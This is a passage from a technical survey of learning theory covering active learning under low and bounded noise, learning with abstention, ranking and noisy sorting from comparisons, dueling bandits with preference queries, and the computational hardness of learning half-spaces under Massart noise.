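A rough calculation shows why the last two columns separate at a = 1. Items whose weight |2η − 1| is about w make up a share of about w^a. Their contribution to the excess error stays below ε if the learner is wrong on at most a fraction ε/w^(1+a) of them. In a class with infinite s, this takes about V·w^(1+a)/ε correct majority labels. Finding each one takes about 1/w² labels, so the group needs V·w^(a−1)/ε in all.

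If a is above 1, the clearest items need most of the labels, and the total is V/ε. If a is below 1, the noisiest items worth learning need most of them. These items have w of about ε^(1/(1+a)), because noisier ones add at most about ε to the error even if the learner gets them all wrong. The total is then V·ε^(−2/(1+a)) labels, whatever the star number. A smooth logistic score gives a = 1, the largest exponent at which a class with an infinite star number does as well as one with a finite star number.

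The Bernstein condition is not enough for this result, although the passive rates under the two conditions agree up to a logarithm. Suppose there are about ε^(−α) items, all with margin ε^(1−α), and each rule singles out one of them. Any two rules differ on at most two items, so the Bernstein condition holds. But every item's label is nearly random, and the learner can't skip any item, because a mistake on just one adds about ε to the error. Testing them all takes about ε^(−(2−α)) labels, which is the passive rate.

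### Where choosing items does not help

Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that an active learner gains nothing in the worst case if the noise is unrestricted. If there is only one item, and its η is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, the learner cannot choose which item to label and needs about 1/ε² labels to find the majority label.

Kääriäinen also showed that bounded noise doesn't help if the best possible rule is outside the class. Suppose the class contains only "always pick the first answer" and "always pick the second". Raters are unanimous on every pair, so h = 1, but they favour the first answer on slightly more or fewer than half of the pairs. To find the better rule, the learner has to estimate that proportion to within about ε. That takes about 1/ε² labels, because a label on one pair gives no information about the others.

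Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, worked out which classes avoid this problem. Under bounded noise, a class that lacks the best possible rule allows exponential savings for every distribution of items only if s is finite and the number of items on which two of its rules can differ is limited. Hardly any useful class meets both requirements.

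Exact ties are another obstacle, because a learner that buys a label whenever it is unsure of the majority will keep buying labels for ties, even though choosing either answer adds no excess error. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, prove that for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every such learner has an expected excess error of at least order 1/B. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) finds a similar limit when items are spread almost evenly. A random sample then already covers the boundary well, and although an active learner can stop buying labels early where the majority is clear, it can't reliably recognise regions where both labels are about equally good.

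### Letting the learner abstain

Another approach is to let the learner decline to answer near coin flips instead of assuming they are rare. In the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 1/2 − γ, where γ is a small reduction from the expected loss of a coin flip. With γ = 0.01, the loss for abstaining is 0.49. In medical imaging, for instance, the learner might pass the items it declines to a human expert.

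Earlier fast rates for the reject option still needed a noise condition. *On Reject and Refine Options in Multicategory Classification* (2017), for example, assumes that few items lie near the boundary between answering and abstaining. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, by Olivier Bousquet and Nikita Zhivotovskiy, removes the condition by letting the learner abstain but comparing its loss with the error of the best rule in the class, which must always answer.

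The proof relies on a simple identity. Take two rules with error rates E₁ and E₂ that differ on a share D of items, and build a third that answers where they agree and abstains where they differ. On every label in the region where they differ, exactly one of the two rules is wrong, so their average error there is 1/2. Abstaining costs 1/2 − γ instead, so the cost of the third rule is

(E₁ + E₂)/2 − γD.

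Let the first rule be the one that ERM picks and the second the best in the class. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the training data can hide a gap between them of at most about √(VD/n). The third rule's cost therefore exceeds E₂ by at most about

½·√(VD/n) − γD.

The gap is small when D is small, and the discount outweighs it when D is large. The excess is largest when D is of order V/(γ²n), where it is of order V/(γn). This is a fast rate, with γ in place of h, and it requires no assumption about the noise or that the class contain the best possible rule.

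In *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, the learner doesn't know which rule is best, so it pairs the ERM rule with every rule whose training error is nearly as low, then picks the pair with the lowest loss on fresh data. The guarantee is of order V·log(n/V)/(γn). If bounded noise also holds and the class contains the best possible rule, the share of items on which the learner abstains shrinks like V/(h²n), up to a logarithmic factor.

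Even a tiny discount γ gives the fast rate, but that rate improves on the slow one only with a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, V/(γn) is smaller than the slow rate √(V/n) only when n exceeds V/γ². With V = 100, that threshold is a million labels for γ = 0.01 and 10,000 for γ = 0.1.

### Abstaining while choosing labels

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy combined this idea with the disagreement-based method. After each round, their learner checks how often the remaining rules differ. If two of them differ on much more than V/(γ²n) of the items, where n is the batch size, abstaining on those items reduces the expected loss by more than label noise could obscure. The learner then stops and returns a rule that abstains on them. This rule's expected loss, including the penalty for abstaining, is below the error of the best rule in the class.

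Unless the noise is bad enough that abstaining is clearly better, the remaining rules differ on at most about V/(γ²n) of the items, and the disagreement region is at most τ times as large. Labeling the part of n items that falls in that region takes about τV/γ² labels, whatever n is, so the round goes as well as it would under bounded noise. The total is about (τV/γ²) log²(1/ε) labels, again with no noise condition and no need for the class to contain the best possible rule.

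This method is hard to run, because it has to keep track of all the remaining rules and find the one with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard even for half-spaces. Zhu and Nowak replaced rules with functions that predict η, and counting mistakes with least squares. Their learner keeps every function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. The predictions of these functions give a range for η(x) on each item. With γ = 0.05, the learner acts as follows:

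- If the range is 0.48 to 0.53, it abstains, because the whole range is within γ of 1/2.
- If the range is 0.52 to 0.70, it answers 1 without buying a label.
- If the range is 0.44 to 0.58, it buys a label.

The algorithm therefore buys a label only when the range is wider than γ. The number of labels needed again grows like 1/γ² times a power of log(1/ε), multiplied by versions of V and τ for functions that predict probabilities. If η is a weighted sum of d features, this version of τ is at most d for every distribution of items, whereas the ordinary τ for half-spaces can grow without limit.

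The improvement comes from a stronger assumption, that the class contains η or a function within about ε of it on every item. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy assume nothing about η. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, extends the approach to neural networks.

### Proper abstention

Abstaining on an item minimizes expected loss only if η(x) is within γ of 1/2. Zhu and Nowak say that a learner has proper abstention if it abstains only on such items. Their learner has this property with high probability, because it abstains only when the whole range for η(x) is within γ of 1/2.

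Under bounded noise, every item's probability of a positive label is at least h/2 away from 1/2. A learner with proper abstention therefore never abstains when γ is below h/2, so it becomes an ordinary classifier. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner comes close to this, abstaining on at most a fraction 4ε/h of items if γ is at most h/4 and the class contains the best possible rule.

Proper abstention also gives a guarantee for learners that must always answer. If the learner flips a coin wherever it would have abstained, its excess error rises by at most γ times the share of items whose label probability is within γ of 1/2. Under low noise this is at most C·γ^(1+a). Setting γ to about ε^(1/(1+a)) keeps the increase near ε. The number of labels grows like 1/γ², so it becomes ε^(−2/(1+a)) up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate, but choosing γ this way requires knowing a. If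 the number of labels is fixed at B, the learner can set γ to about 1/√B instead.

For a finite list of M functions under bounded noise, Zhu and Nowak remove the dependence of the number of labels on ε. The number is of order log(M/δ)/h² times the eluder dimension, a measure of the list's complexity. The dependence on ε can't be removed for every class, since finding a cutoff takes at least about log(1/ε) labels even without noise.

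### What abstention gives up

The guarantees for abstaining learners don't ensure that the learner abstains on the right items. To match the best rule that can also abstain, the learner would have to distinguish an item with η = 1/2 + γ − 2ε from one with η = 1/2 + γ + 2ε, which again takes about 1/ε² labels. The hard cases are then at the edges of the abstention band instead of at η = 1/2.

Someone also has to handle the items the learner declines, with a loss of at most 1/2 − γ on each. If half of all items have nearly random labels and the learner ends up guessing on them, setting γ = 0.01 can add as much as 0.005 to the excess error. More labels won't remove this error unless γ shrinks too.

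An expert may do better than a coin flip if the raters are split because some of them are mistaken. But if their tastes differ, an expert can't predict the next rater's choice any better than the learner can, and the true loss from abstaining is 1/2. The fast rate depends on a loss below 1/2, so it doesn't apply here, and a developer would do better to record the pair as a tie.

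## 2008 to 2023: from labels to comparisons

So far a pair of answers has counted as one item with a yes-or-no label. That works when no two pairs share an answer, but they often do. If A loses to both B and C because someone happened to grade A too low, the two results are one piece of evidence. A developer also usually wants an ordering, or at least the best answer, and a rule for pairs may provide neither, because it can pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

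### Ranking from all pairs

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, study a learner that sees n independent items, each with a noisy label, and must predict which of two new items has the higher label. In the simplest case the labels are 0 or 1, as when a lender records which borrowers repaid. A rule errs on a pair if it ranks an item labelled 0 above one labelled 1, and pairs with equal labels don't count. The best possible rule ranks x above x′ whenever η(x) > η(x′), and reversing this order adds |η(x) − η(x′)| to the expected error. This difference plays the same role as |2η(x) − 1| in classification.

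The natural training error is the share of mistakes among all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This is a U-statistic, an average of one fixed function over all pairs from an independent sample. A thousand items give 499,500 pairs but only 1,000 independent labels, so we can't apply Bernstein's inequality to the pairs directly.

Wassily Hoeffding's decomposition gets around this. For a rule t and two training items i and j, let Z(i, j) be 1 if only t errs on the pair, −1 if only the best possible rule does, and 0 otherwise. Let z(i) be the average of Z(i, j) over all possible partners j, with item i and its label held fixed. Then

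average of Z over all pairs − e(t) = (2/n)·Σ( z(i) − e(t) ) + remainder.

The sum has n independent terms, and the remainder is only of order V/n for all rules in the class at once. The usual argument for ERM therefore works with the variance of z in place of the variance of Z. If that variance is at most a constant times e(t)^α, and the class contains the best possible rule, the excess ranking error of ERM is at most of order (V·log n/n)^(1/(2−α)).

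The variance of z can be small under very mild conditions. Let M(x) be the share of partners that t puts in the wrong order with x. Since z is never larger than M in size, its variance is at most E[M(X)²]. Now suppose η(X) has a density of at most b, so that no value of η is too common. At most a share 2bu of items then have η within u of η(x). If we take u = M(x)/(4b), at least half of the misordered partners differ from x by more than u, so together they add at least M(x)²/(8b) to the expected error. Averaging over x gives

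E[M(X)²] ≤ 8b·e(t).

This is the case α = 1, and the rate is V·log n/n. Clémençon and colleagues get nearly the same result from a different condition, which requires the average of |η(x) − η(X′)|^(−α) over partners X′ to be bounded for every x. A bounded density guarantees this for every α below 1, so their rate is n^(−1+ε) for any ε > 0. Their condition fails at α = 1 when η varies smoothly, but the direct argument doesn't rely on it.

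In classification, a smooth η typically gives a = 1 and the rate n^(−2/3). A learner splitting the same n items into n/2 separate pairs would do no better, because the variance of Z is bounded by E[M(X)] instead of E[M(X)²], and E[M(X)] can be as large as a constant times √e(t). Clémençon and colleagues point out that getting the 1/n rate from separate pairs this way would require a minimum difference between η(x) and η(x′) for every pair, which is possible only if η takes discrete values. With V = 100 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, separate pairs give an excess error of 0.01 and all pairs give 0.001. Using all pairs works better because each item has only a few close rivals, and its comparisons with the other items show roughly where it belongs.

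Computing over all pairs can be slow when n is large. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) shows that sampling far fewer than n² pairs is enough to get the same fast rates.

The faster ranking rate depends on where the noise comes from. It suits data in which people grade items one at a time and the learner derives the comparisons from the grades, so each item has one noisy label that is used in all of its comparisons. In Chatbot Arena the noise is in the vote, and most votes concern a new question with new answers. These votes are separate pairs, so the classification rates apply to them.

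### Sorting with unreliable comparisons

In noisy sorting, the learner orders a fixed list of n items using noisy comparisons. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assume that each comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. This is bounded noise with h = 2γ. They also assume that the learner cannot repeat a comparison, as when two football teams have already played their match. With repeats the problem is easy, since a standard sorting method that makes each comparison about log n times recovers the true order.

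Without repeated comparisons, the exact order cannot be recovered reliably, because there is only one noisy answer about which of two neighbours ranks higher. But the order that contradicts the fewest answers, which is again ERM, is close to the true one. Suppose a wrong order differs from the true order on m pairs. It can contradict as few answers as the true order only if at least half of the answers on those pairs are wrong, which has probability at most exp(−m·h²/2). If items have moved c places on average, m is at least cn/2, so this probability is at most exp(−c·n·h²/4). The number of such orders grows only like (K·c)ⁿ, where K is a constant. So once c is well above (1/h²)·log(1/h), probably none of them contradicts as few answers as the true order.

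The average item ends up a bounded number of places from its true position, however long the list is. Braverman and Mossel show that in a list of n items, even the worst-placed item is off by at most order log n places.

This also makes the order possible to compute. For arbitrary answers, finding the order with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard. But if every item is within k places of where it should be, a program can solve short stretches of the list and combine them in about n²·2^(6k) steps, which is polynomial in n when k is of order log n. Braverman and Mossel keep the list nearly sorted by inserting one item at a time, and need about n·log n comparisons. But their running time is n raised to a power of order 1/h⁴, where h is the margin, so halving the margin multiplies the exponent in this bound by 16. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives a more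 practical algorithm for when all comparisons are equally reliable. With N comparisons of random pairs, it puts every item within about (n²/N)·log n·log log n places of its true position.

Bounded noise is least plausible for adjacent answers in the ranking, because it requires people to tell the 500th best of 1,000 answers from the 501st with a fixed minimum reliability. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and the rewards of n answers span a range R. Some adjacent pair has a reward gap of at most R/(n − 1), and the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so raters get that pair right with probability at most 1/2 + R/(4(n − 1)). If R = 6, the best answer beats the worst 99.75% of the time, but raters are right at most 51.5% of the time on the closest pair among 100 answers and 50.15% among 1,000. The theorem assumes h stays fixed as n grows, but with R fixed, h has to shrink at least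 as fast as 1/n.

How much near ties matter depends on how we count mistakes. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, count every pair in the wrong order as a full mistake, however close the two options are. They prove that efficient learning is then impossible for some distributions of pairs whenever the preference probability passes continuously through 1/2, as it does under Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. Their example is a dataset made up of a single, extremely close pair. Measuring excess error instead avoids the problem, because a mistake on that pair adds almost nothing to it. For developers who need the right order even for near ties, Ge and colleagues show that the low-noise condition makes that order learnable for linear rewards, provided the features are reasonably spread out.

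### Comparisons as a cheaper kind of question

Comparisons can also help when the goal is still a yes-or-no rule. A doctor may find it hard to say exactly how ill a patient is but easy to say which of two patients looks healthier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, let the learner ask for labels and also ask which of two items is more likely to be positive. Their algorithm, ADGAC, labels a batch of items as follows:

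1. Sort the batch using comparisons. For m items, this takes about m·log m of them.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups.
3. Run a binary search over the groups. At each step, buy labels for a random sample from one group and take the majority.
4. Give every item above the boundary group the label 1 and every item below it the label 0. The boundary group gets its own majority label.

Sorting the items reduces a problem with many features to finding one cutoff on a line. Finding the cutoff still requires labels, because adding the same amount to every item's score moves the cutoff without changing any comparison.

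Xu and colleagues replace the step that requests labels in a disagreement-based active learner with ADGAC. Their target ε is the share of items on which the learned rule differs from the best possible one. The following counts omit constants and logarithms, and τ is again the disagreement coefficient.

| Noise in the labels | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | All questions, with comparisons |
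|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | τV·ε^(−2/a) | ε^(−2/a) | τ·ε^(−2/a) + τV |
| Bounded noise | τV | a power of log(1/ε) | τV |

For a = 1, V = 100, τ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs two million labels without comparisons, but only 10,000 if it also uses about as many comparisons. The factor ε^(−2/a) comes from finding the cutoff. The margin is at least about ε^(1/a) for all but a share ε of the items, and finding a group's majority at that margin takes about ε^(−2/a) labels.

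The comparisons have to be very accurate, however. Xu and colleagues count a comparison as wrong if it puts an item whose best label is 1 below an item whose best label is 0. Under bounded noise in the labels, the share of wrong comparisons must be at most about ε². A limit of about this size is unavoidable if the labels are used only to find a cutoff. If the comparisons place a share ε of the positive items just below a share ε of the negative ones, only about ε² of all pairs are in the wrong order, but every cutoff mislabels at least a share ε of the items.

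When the labels satisfy the low-noise condition, the guarantee requires that no more than a share of about ε^(2(1+a)/a) of the comparisons be wrong, which is one in a hundred million for a = 1 and ε = 0.01. Raters won't be that accurate when comparing items just either side of the boundary. Xu and colleagues suggest first using the noisy comparisons to learn a more accurate comparison rule. This takes few comparisons if their noise is bounded. But if they satisfy only the low-noise condition with exponent 1, the number needed grows like ε^(−8), or 10^16 in the example, which is more than the number of labels saved. The guaranteed benefit therefore depends on the comparisons being much less noisy than the labels.

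### Leaving out the close pairs

Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, assume bounded noise in both labels and comparisons and seek a stronger guarantee. The learner may leave a small share ε of items unlabeled, but with high probability it must label all the others correctly.

The learner first sorts a sample with a version of Braverman and Mossel's method. No item is off by more than order log n places, so items far apart in the sorted list are almost certainly in the right order. The learner keeps only a well-separated subset. It then labels a new item only if every half-space consistent with these cleaned answers gives that item the same label, which a linear program can check.

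For half-spaces in d dimensions and a broad family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, the number of questions grows like d·log³(1/ε). With labels alone, it must grow like a power of 1/ε if the boundary need not pass through the origin. For some distributions, no finite number of labels can rule out mistakes. However, the bound contains a factor of (2/h)^10, which is about a million at h = 0.5.

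Hopkins and colleagues also think that comparisons between very close items should be arbitrarily noisy, so they analyse a low-noise version in which the margin of a comparison shrinks as a power of the difference between the two scores. When the items' scores are spread out near the boundary, this power is 1/a, and the number of questions is of order ε^(−14/a) for a fixed dimension. By their comparison, this improves on Hanneke and Yang's label-only learner only when a is above 14, and a smooth logistic score has a = 1. They conclude that the main benefit of comparisons in this setting is reliability, and prove that some polynomial growth in 1/ε is unavoidable.

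### Finding the best option

Many applications don't need a complete ranking. A chatbot has to give a good answer, but it doesn't have to rank the bad ones. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and must balance trying them out against using the one that looks best. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the many versions of this problem and sorts them mainly by their assumptions about the preferences. The most general setup in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) lets an adversary change the winning probabilities every round.

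Regret in this setting is the total reward lost over T rounds by not playing the best option. Suppose the best of A options is ahead of each of the others by Δ. Ruling out one inferior option takes about 1/Δ² comparisons, each of which loses about Δ, so the total regret is about A/Δ. Ignoring the gap loses at most ΔT. These two amounts are equal at Δ = √(A/T), where the regret is √(AT). The same trade-off puts the change between slow and fast rates at h = √(V/n) in classification.

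### AURORA

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, extend this problem by giving each round its own context x, such as a user's question, and letting the learner decide whether to ask for a comparison. A preference function f(x, y, y′) measures how much better option y is than option y′, for example as a difference in rewards. A rater prefers y with probability σ(f(x, y, y′)) under the logistic model. The class of functions must contain the true one, and every function in it must be transitive.

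Their algorithm, AURORA, does the following in each round:

1. It keeps every preference function that stays close to the predictions it made on past questions, with a total squared difference of at most β.
2. It lists the options that at least one of these plausible functions ranks first in the current context.
3. If the list has one option, it plays that option and asks nothing. Otherwise it plays two options from the list and asks which is better.

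With high probability, the true function always stays in the plausible set. When it does, and the list has only one option, that option is the best one, so the learner loses nothing by not asking.

To bound the number of questions, let the width w of a round be the largest disagreement between plausible functions about any two listed options. Suppose the list contains the best option y* and another option y. The true function puts y* ahead of y by at least Δ, while some plausible function puts y level with y* or ahead of it, so w ≥ Δ whenever a question is asked.

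The eluder dimension d limits how often the plausible functions can disagree widely. It is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which the earlier answers never pin down the next one, which for linear functions is roughly the number of features. The number of rounds in which the plausible functions disagree by more than w about the pair the learner plays is at most about βd/w². At first AURORA picks both options at random from the list, so it may miss the widest pair, which adds a factor of A². The learner loses at most about w per round, so its total loss in this phase is at most about A²βd/Δ.

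AURORA also tracks the sum of the widths. When the sum reaches √(AT/β), it starts to favour options with high predicted rewards, which keeps the regret below about √(ATβ) whatever the gap. If it never switches, the number of questions is at most about A²βd/Δ². If it does switch, √(AT/β) must be below A²βd/Δ. Rearranging gives T ≤ A³β³d²/Δ², which also limits the number of questions, since the learner can't ask more than T. The square on d comes from this case, and Sekhari and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could improve it.

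Leaving out A, β and logarithms, the results are

regret of order min{√T, d/Δ} and queries of order min{T, d²/Δ²}.

With T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and Δ = 0.2, this gives a regret of 50 instead of 1,000, using 2,500 queries. But the factors we left out are large. By the paper's formula, β is above 3,700 for the logistic model at 95% confidence, and the bound on queries contains β³. Even with two options and the same d and Δ, that bound falls below T only after more than 10^15 rounds. The result is therefore useful for showing how regret and queries scale with Δ. Sekhari and colleagues prove that this scaling is right by showing that any learner with worst-case regret of order √(AT) needs about A/Δ² queries on some problem. AURORA doesn't need to know Δ.

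### The gap as a bounded-noise condition

A uniform gap means that in every context the best option is ahead of every other option by at least Δ. Under the logistic model, raters then prefer it with probability at least σ(Δ). So every comparison that involves the best option satisfies the bounded-noise condition with

h = 2σ(Δ) − 1,

which is about Δ/2 when Δ is small. Comparisons between other options can be as noisy as they like.

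For example, suppose four answers have rewards 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.39. The gap between the best and second best is 0.6, so raters pick the best answer at least 64.6% of the time and h is 0.29. The other three answers are tied or nearly tied, which would violate the assumption for noisy sorting but makes no difference here. If 10 answers have rewards spread at random over an interval of length 1, the average gap is 0.09 between the best and second best, but 0.01 between the closest two.

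But the gap has to hold in every context. In the same example, the top two answers are within u of each other on about a 10u share of the questions when u is small, so for any fixed Δ, a long enough run of questions will include one with a gap smaller than Δ. This is the low-noise condition with exponent 1, applied to the gap between the best two options. The uniform gap also fails if a language model can phrase the best answer in two equally good ways, because the gap is then zero.

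Sekhari and colleagues also give a version without a uniform gap. It adds a term for T_u, the number of rounds in which the best option is ahead by at most u, and they note that T_u is small under the low-noise condition. If T_u is about T·u^a, then again leaving out A and β, the regret is at most of order

T·u^a + d/u

for the best choice of u, which gives d^(a/(1+a))·T^(1/(1+a)). For a = 3 this grows like T^(1/4). For a = 1 it is √(dT), no better than the worst case, and the same calculation for the number of queries gives T, so the learner may have to ask every time. Part of the trouble is that the bound charges every near tie in full, although choosing the second-best option there loses at most u. A sharper analysis might therefore show some benefit at a = 1.

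Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the dependence on the number of options for linear rewards with d features. Their algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ and makes on the order of d²/Δ² queries. But it needs Δ as an input to decide when to query, and the regret counts only one of the two options played, while the other is chosen at random.

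They also tested a practical version on a 7-billion-parameter language model. This version builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When the model predicts with high confidence which answer people would prefer, the method uses that prediction as the label instead of asking a person. The method used about half as many preference labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a collection of standard benchmarks. Many of the labels were evidently redundant for this model, but that doesn't show that a uniform gap exists, because the model could be confident about easy pairs with or without one.

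## 2015 to 2026: the computing cost of learning with bounded noise

Most of the bounds so far are on the number of labels needed, not on computing time. Running ERM by checking every candidate rule takes far too long even for simple classes. With 100 features, half-spaces through the origin can divide 10,000 items into two groups in about 10^240 ways. If some half-space fits every label, linear programming finds one quickly. But a few wrong labels usually rule out a perfect fit, and ERM is then NP-hard.

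That hardness result is for arbitrary labels. Bounded noise is much more restricted, so an algorithm could still get close to the best possible rule in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the number of features d and of 1/ε. Researchers have studied this question mostly for half-spaces. Linear rewards lead to half-spaces through the origin.

In this section the labels are +1 and −1. As before, ρ(x) is the probability that the label of x differs from the best possible rule's answer, ρ_max is the upper bound on ρ(x), and h = 1 − 2ρ_max.

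### Why constant flips are easy to undo

In Kearns's statistical query model, a learner requests the population average of a bounded function q(x, y) of an item and its label, and receives an answer correct to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual labels. In practice, averaging q over about 1/τ² labelled items gives such an answer. Almost all known learning algorithms either work this way or have a version that does.

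Such a learner can correct for constant flips. Let A be the average of q with the correct labels, and B the average with every label reversed. If each label flips with probability ρ, the noisy average is (1 − ρ)A + ρB. The sum A + B includes both possible labels of every item, so the learner can estimate it without any labels. Then

A = (noisy average − ρ(A + B)) / (1 − 2ρ).

*Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) recounts Kearns's theorem that any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable when labels are flipped at any constant rate below 1/2.

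If the flip probability varies, the noisy average is A − E[ρ(X)·(q(X, Y) − q(X, −Y))], where Y is the correct label. To correct it, the learner would have to know how often raters mislabel each item.

### Cleaner labels can make an algorithm worse

*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) points out that labels with bounded noise are more informative than labels flipped at a constant maximum rate, because the flip probability can only be lower, but that this doesn't make the problem easier for algorithms. An algorithm designed for constant flips may rely on mistakes being equally common everywhere.

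For example, suppose two features describe each pair of answers: how much more accurate the first answer is, and how much longer. The pairs lie evenly around a circle, and for every pair, most raters prefer the more accurate answer. A simple algorithm multiplies each pair's label y by its feature vector x and uses the average of these products as its weights. If raters mislabel 40% of pairs everywhere on the circle, the algorithm puts all its weight on accuracy, because the effects of length cancel out.

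If the raters stop making mistakes whenever the more accurate answer is also the longer one, half of the labels become perfect and the rest are as noisy as before. But length no longer cancels out, and the algorithm gives it two-thirds as much weight as it gives accuracy. Even with unlimited data, the learned rule now picks the wrong answer on about 19% of pairs. Logistic regression also gives length a positive weight.

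*Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2015) proves that neither averaging nor minimizing the hinge loss can bring the excess error arbitrarily close to zero, even when items are spread evenly over a ball. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) shows that, for arbitrary distributions, minimizing a convex surrogate loss over linear scores can't guarantee accuracy even slightly better than guessing, whichever loss the learner picks.

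### Efficient learning when items are well spread

Awasthi and colleagues also found the first polynomial-time algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best half-space under bounded noise. It starts with a rough guess and repeats three steps:

1. Buy labels only for items in a thin band around the current boundary.
2. Minimize the hinge loss on those labels, considering only half-spaces close to the current one.
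3. Make the band narrower.

The method works because the noise bound holds in every part of the data, so raters mislabel at most a share ρ_max of the items in any band. By contrast, an adversary free to choose which labels to corrupt could put all the errors in the band. Each round shrinks the angle between the guess and the best half-space by a constant factor, so the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

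However, the proof holds only for items spread evenly over a ball and a margin h above 1 − 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, which allows fewer than two wrong labels in a million. Later algorithms tolerate far more noise. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026), polynomial time is enough for Gaussian items if the boundary passes through the origin, as it does for linear rewards. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, the best known running time is d raised to a power of order log(1/ε), and no statistical query algorithm can be much faster.

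Real features may not be Gaussian, in which case these guarantees don't apply. The 2026 algorithm therefore tests its assumptions. It finds a candidate half-space and cuts the data into thin strips parallel to the boundary. Then it checks whether each strip holds the right share of items, whether the items in it have roughly Gaussian moments, and whether the labels agree with the candidate as often as bounded noise implies. If any check fails, the algorithm returns nothing. If all pass, the candidate's error is probably within ε of the lowest error of any half-space, whether or not the assumptions hold.

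This protection takes a lot of computing time. Even for boundaries through the origin, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/h², ignoring constants and logarithms. That power is 4 for h = 0.5 and 100 for h = 0.1.

### An algorithm for any distribution

Progress was much slower without assumptions about the items. Sloan had asked in 1988 whether efficient learning was possible even for a simple special case of half-spaces. Until 2019, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed an error of 49% when at most 1% of labels were wrong.

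Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos solved this with a loss that penalizes mistakes and gives a smaller reward for correct answers. Scale the items and the weight vector w to have length at most 1. A label that disagrees with w costs (1 − λ)·|w·x|, and a label that agrees costs −λ·|w·x|. The average loss on item x is then

(err(x) − λ)·|w·x|,

where err(x) is the probability that the label disagrees with w. Now set λ slightly above ρ_max. The best half-space has err(x) = ρ(x), which is below λ on every item, so its average loss is negative. Since the loss is convex, gradient descent can find a w with negative average loss too.

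This w may still have a high error overall, because items far from its boundary count for more in the loss. But for some distance T, its error on items farther than T from the boundary must be below λ. Otherwise, adding up over all distances would give an average loss of zero or more.

The algorithm uses w to classify the items beyond the cutoff distance T, sets them aside, and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when about a fraction ε of the items remains. The result is a list of half-spaces, each with its own cutoff distance, with a total error of at most about ρ_max + ε. Later algorithms achieve the same error with a single half-space.

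The ceiling, ρ_max, can be far above the best possible error. Suppose raters are unanimous on seven-eighths of pairs and split 60 to 40 on the others. The average flip rate is 0.05, so the best possible rule has an error of 0.05, and ERM would approach it with enough labels. But the ceiling is 0.4, so the efficient algorithm is only proven to get its error down to about 0.4, though it may do much better on a particular dataset.

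### Evidence that the gap will remain

Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant times ρ_max. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, removed the constant, so the 2019 guarantee is the best possible for such algorithms. Their result holds even if raters are unanimous on nearly all items and the best half-space is almost always right.

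For example, suppose ρ_max = 0.4 and 60% of labels are +1, so always answering +1 has an error of 0.4. Items with either label follow the same Gaussian distribution in every direction except one. In that hidden direction, the two groups occupy mostly separate intervals, but their means, variances and many higher moments nearly match those of a Gaussian. A polynomial in the hidden direction separates the groups, and it becomes a half-space once the features include products of the original measurements.

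A learner that doesn't know the direction gets almost the same answers to its queries as it would if the labels were unrelated to the items. To do better than always predicting +1, it needs either more precise queries or a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial in d.

The problem is easy again when the best possible error is at most of order log(d)/d, because some reasonably large batches of items then contain no wrong labels, and linear programming can fit such a batch.

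Statistical query bounds don't cover every algorithm. The known exceptions use Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations exactly. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, therefore relied on a cryptographic assumption. The Learning with Errors problem is to distinguish noisy linear equations in a hidden vector, modulo an integer, from random numbers. If this problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant times ρ_max. This result covers more algorithms than Nasser and Tiegel's theorem but doesn't rule out reducing the error by a constant factor.

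All three results are about the worst combination of items and noise, so they don't show that a typical set of human preferences is hard to learn from.

### Two kinds of margin

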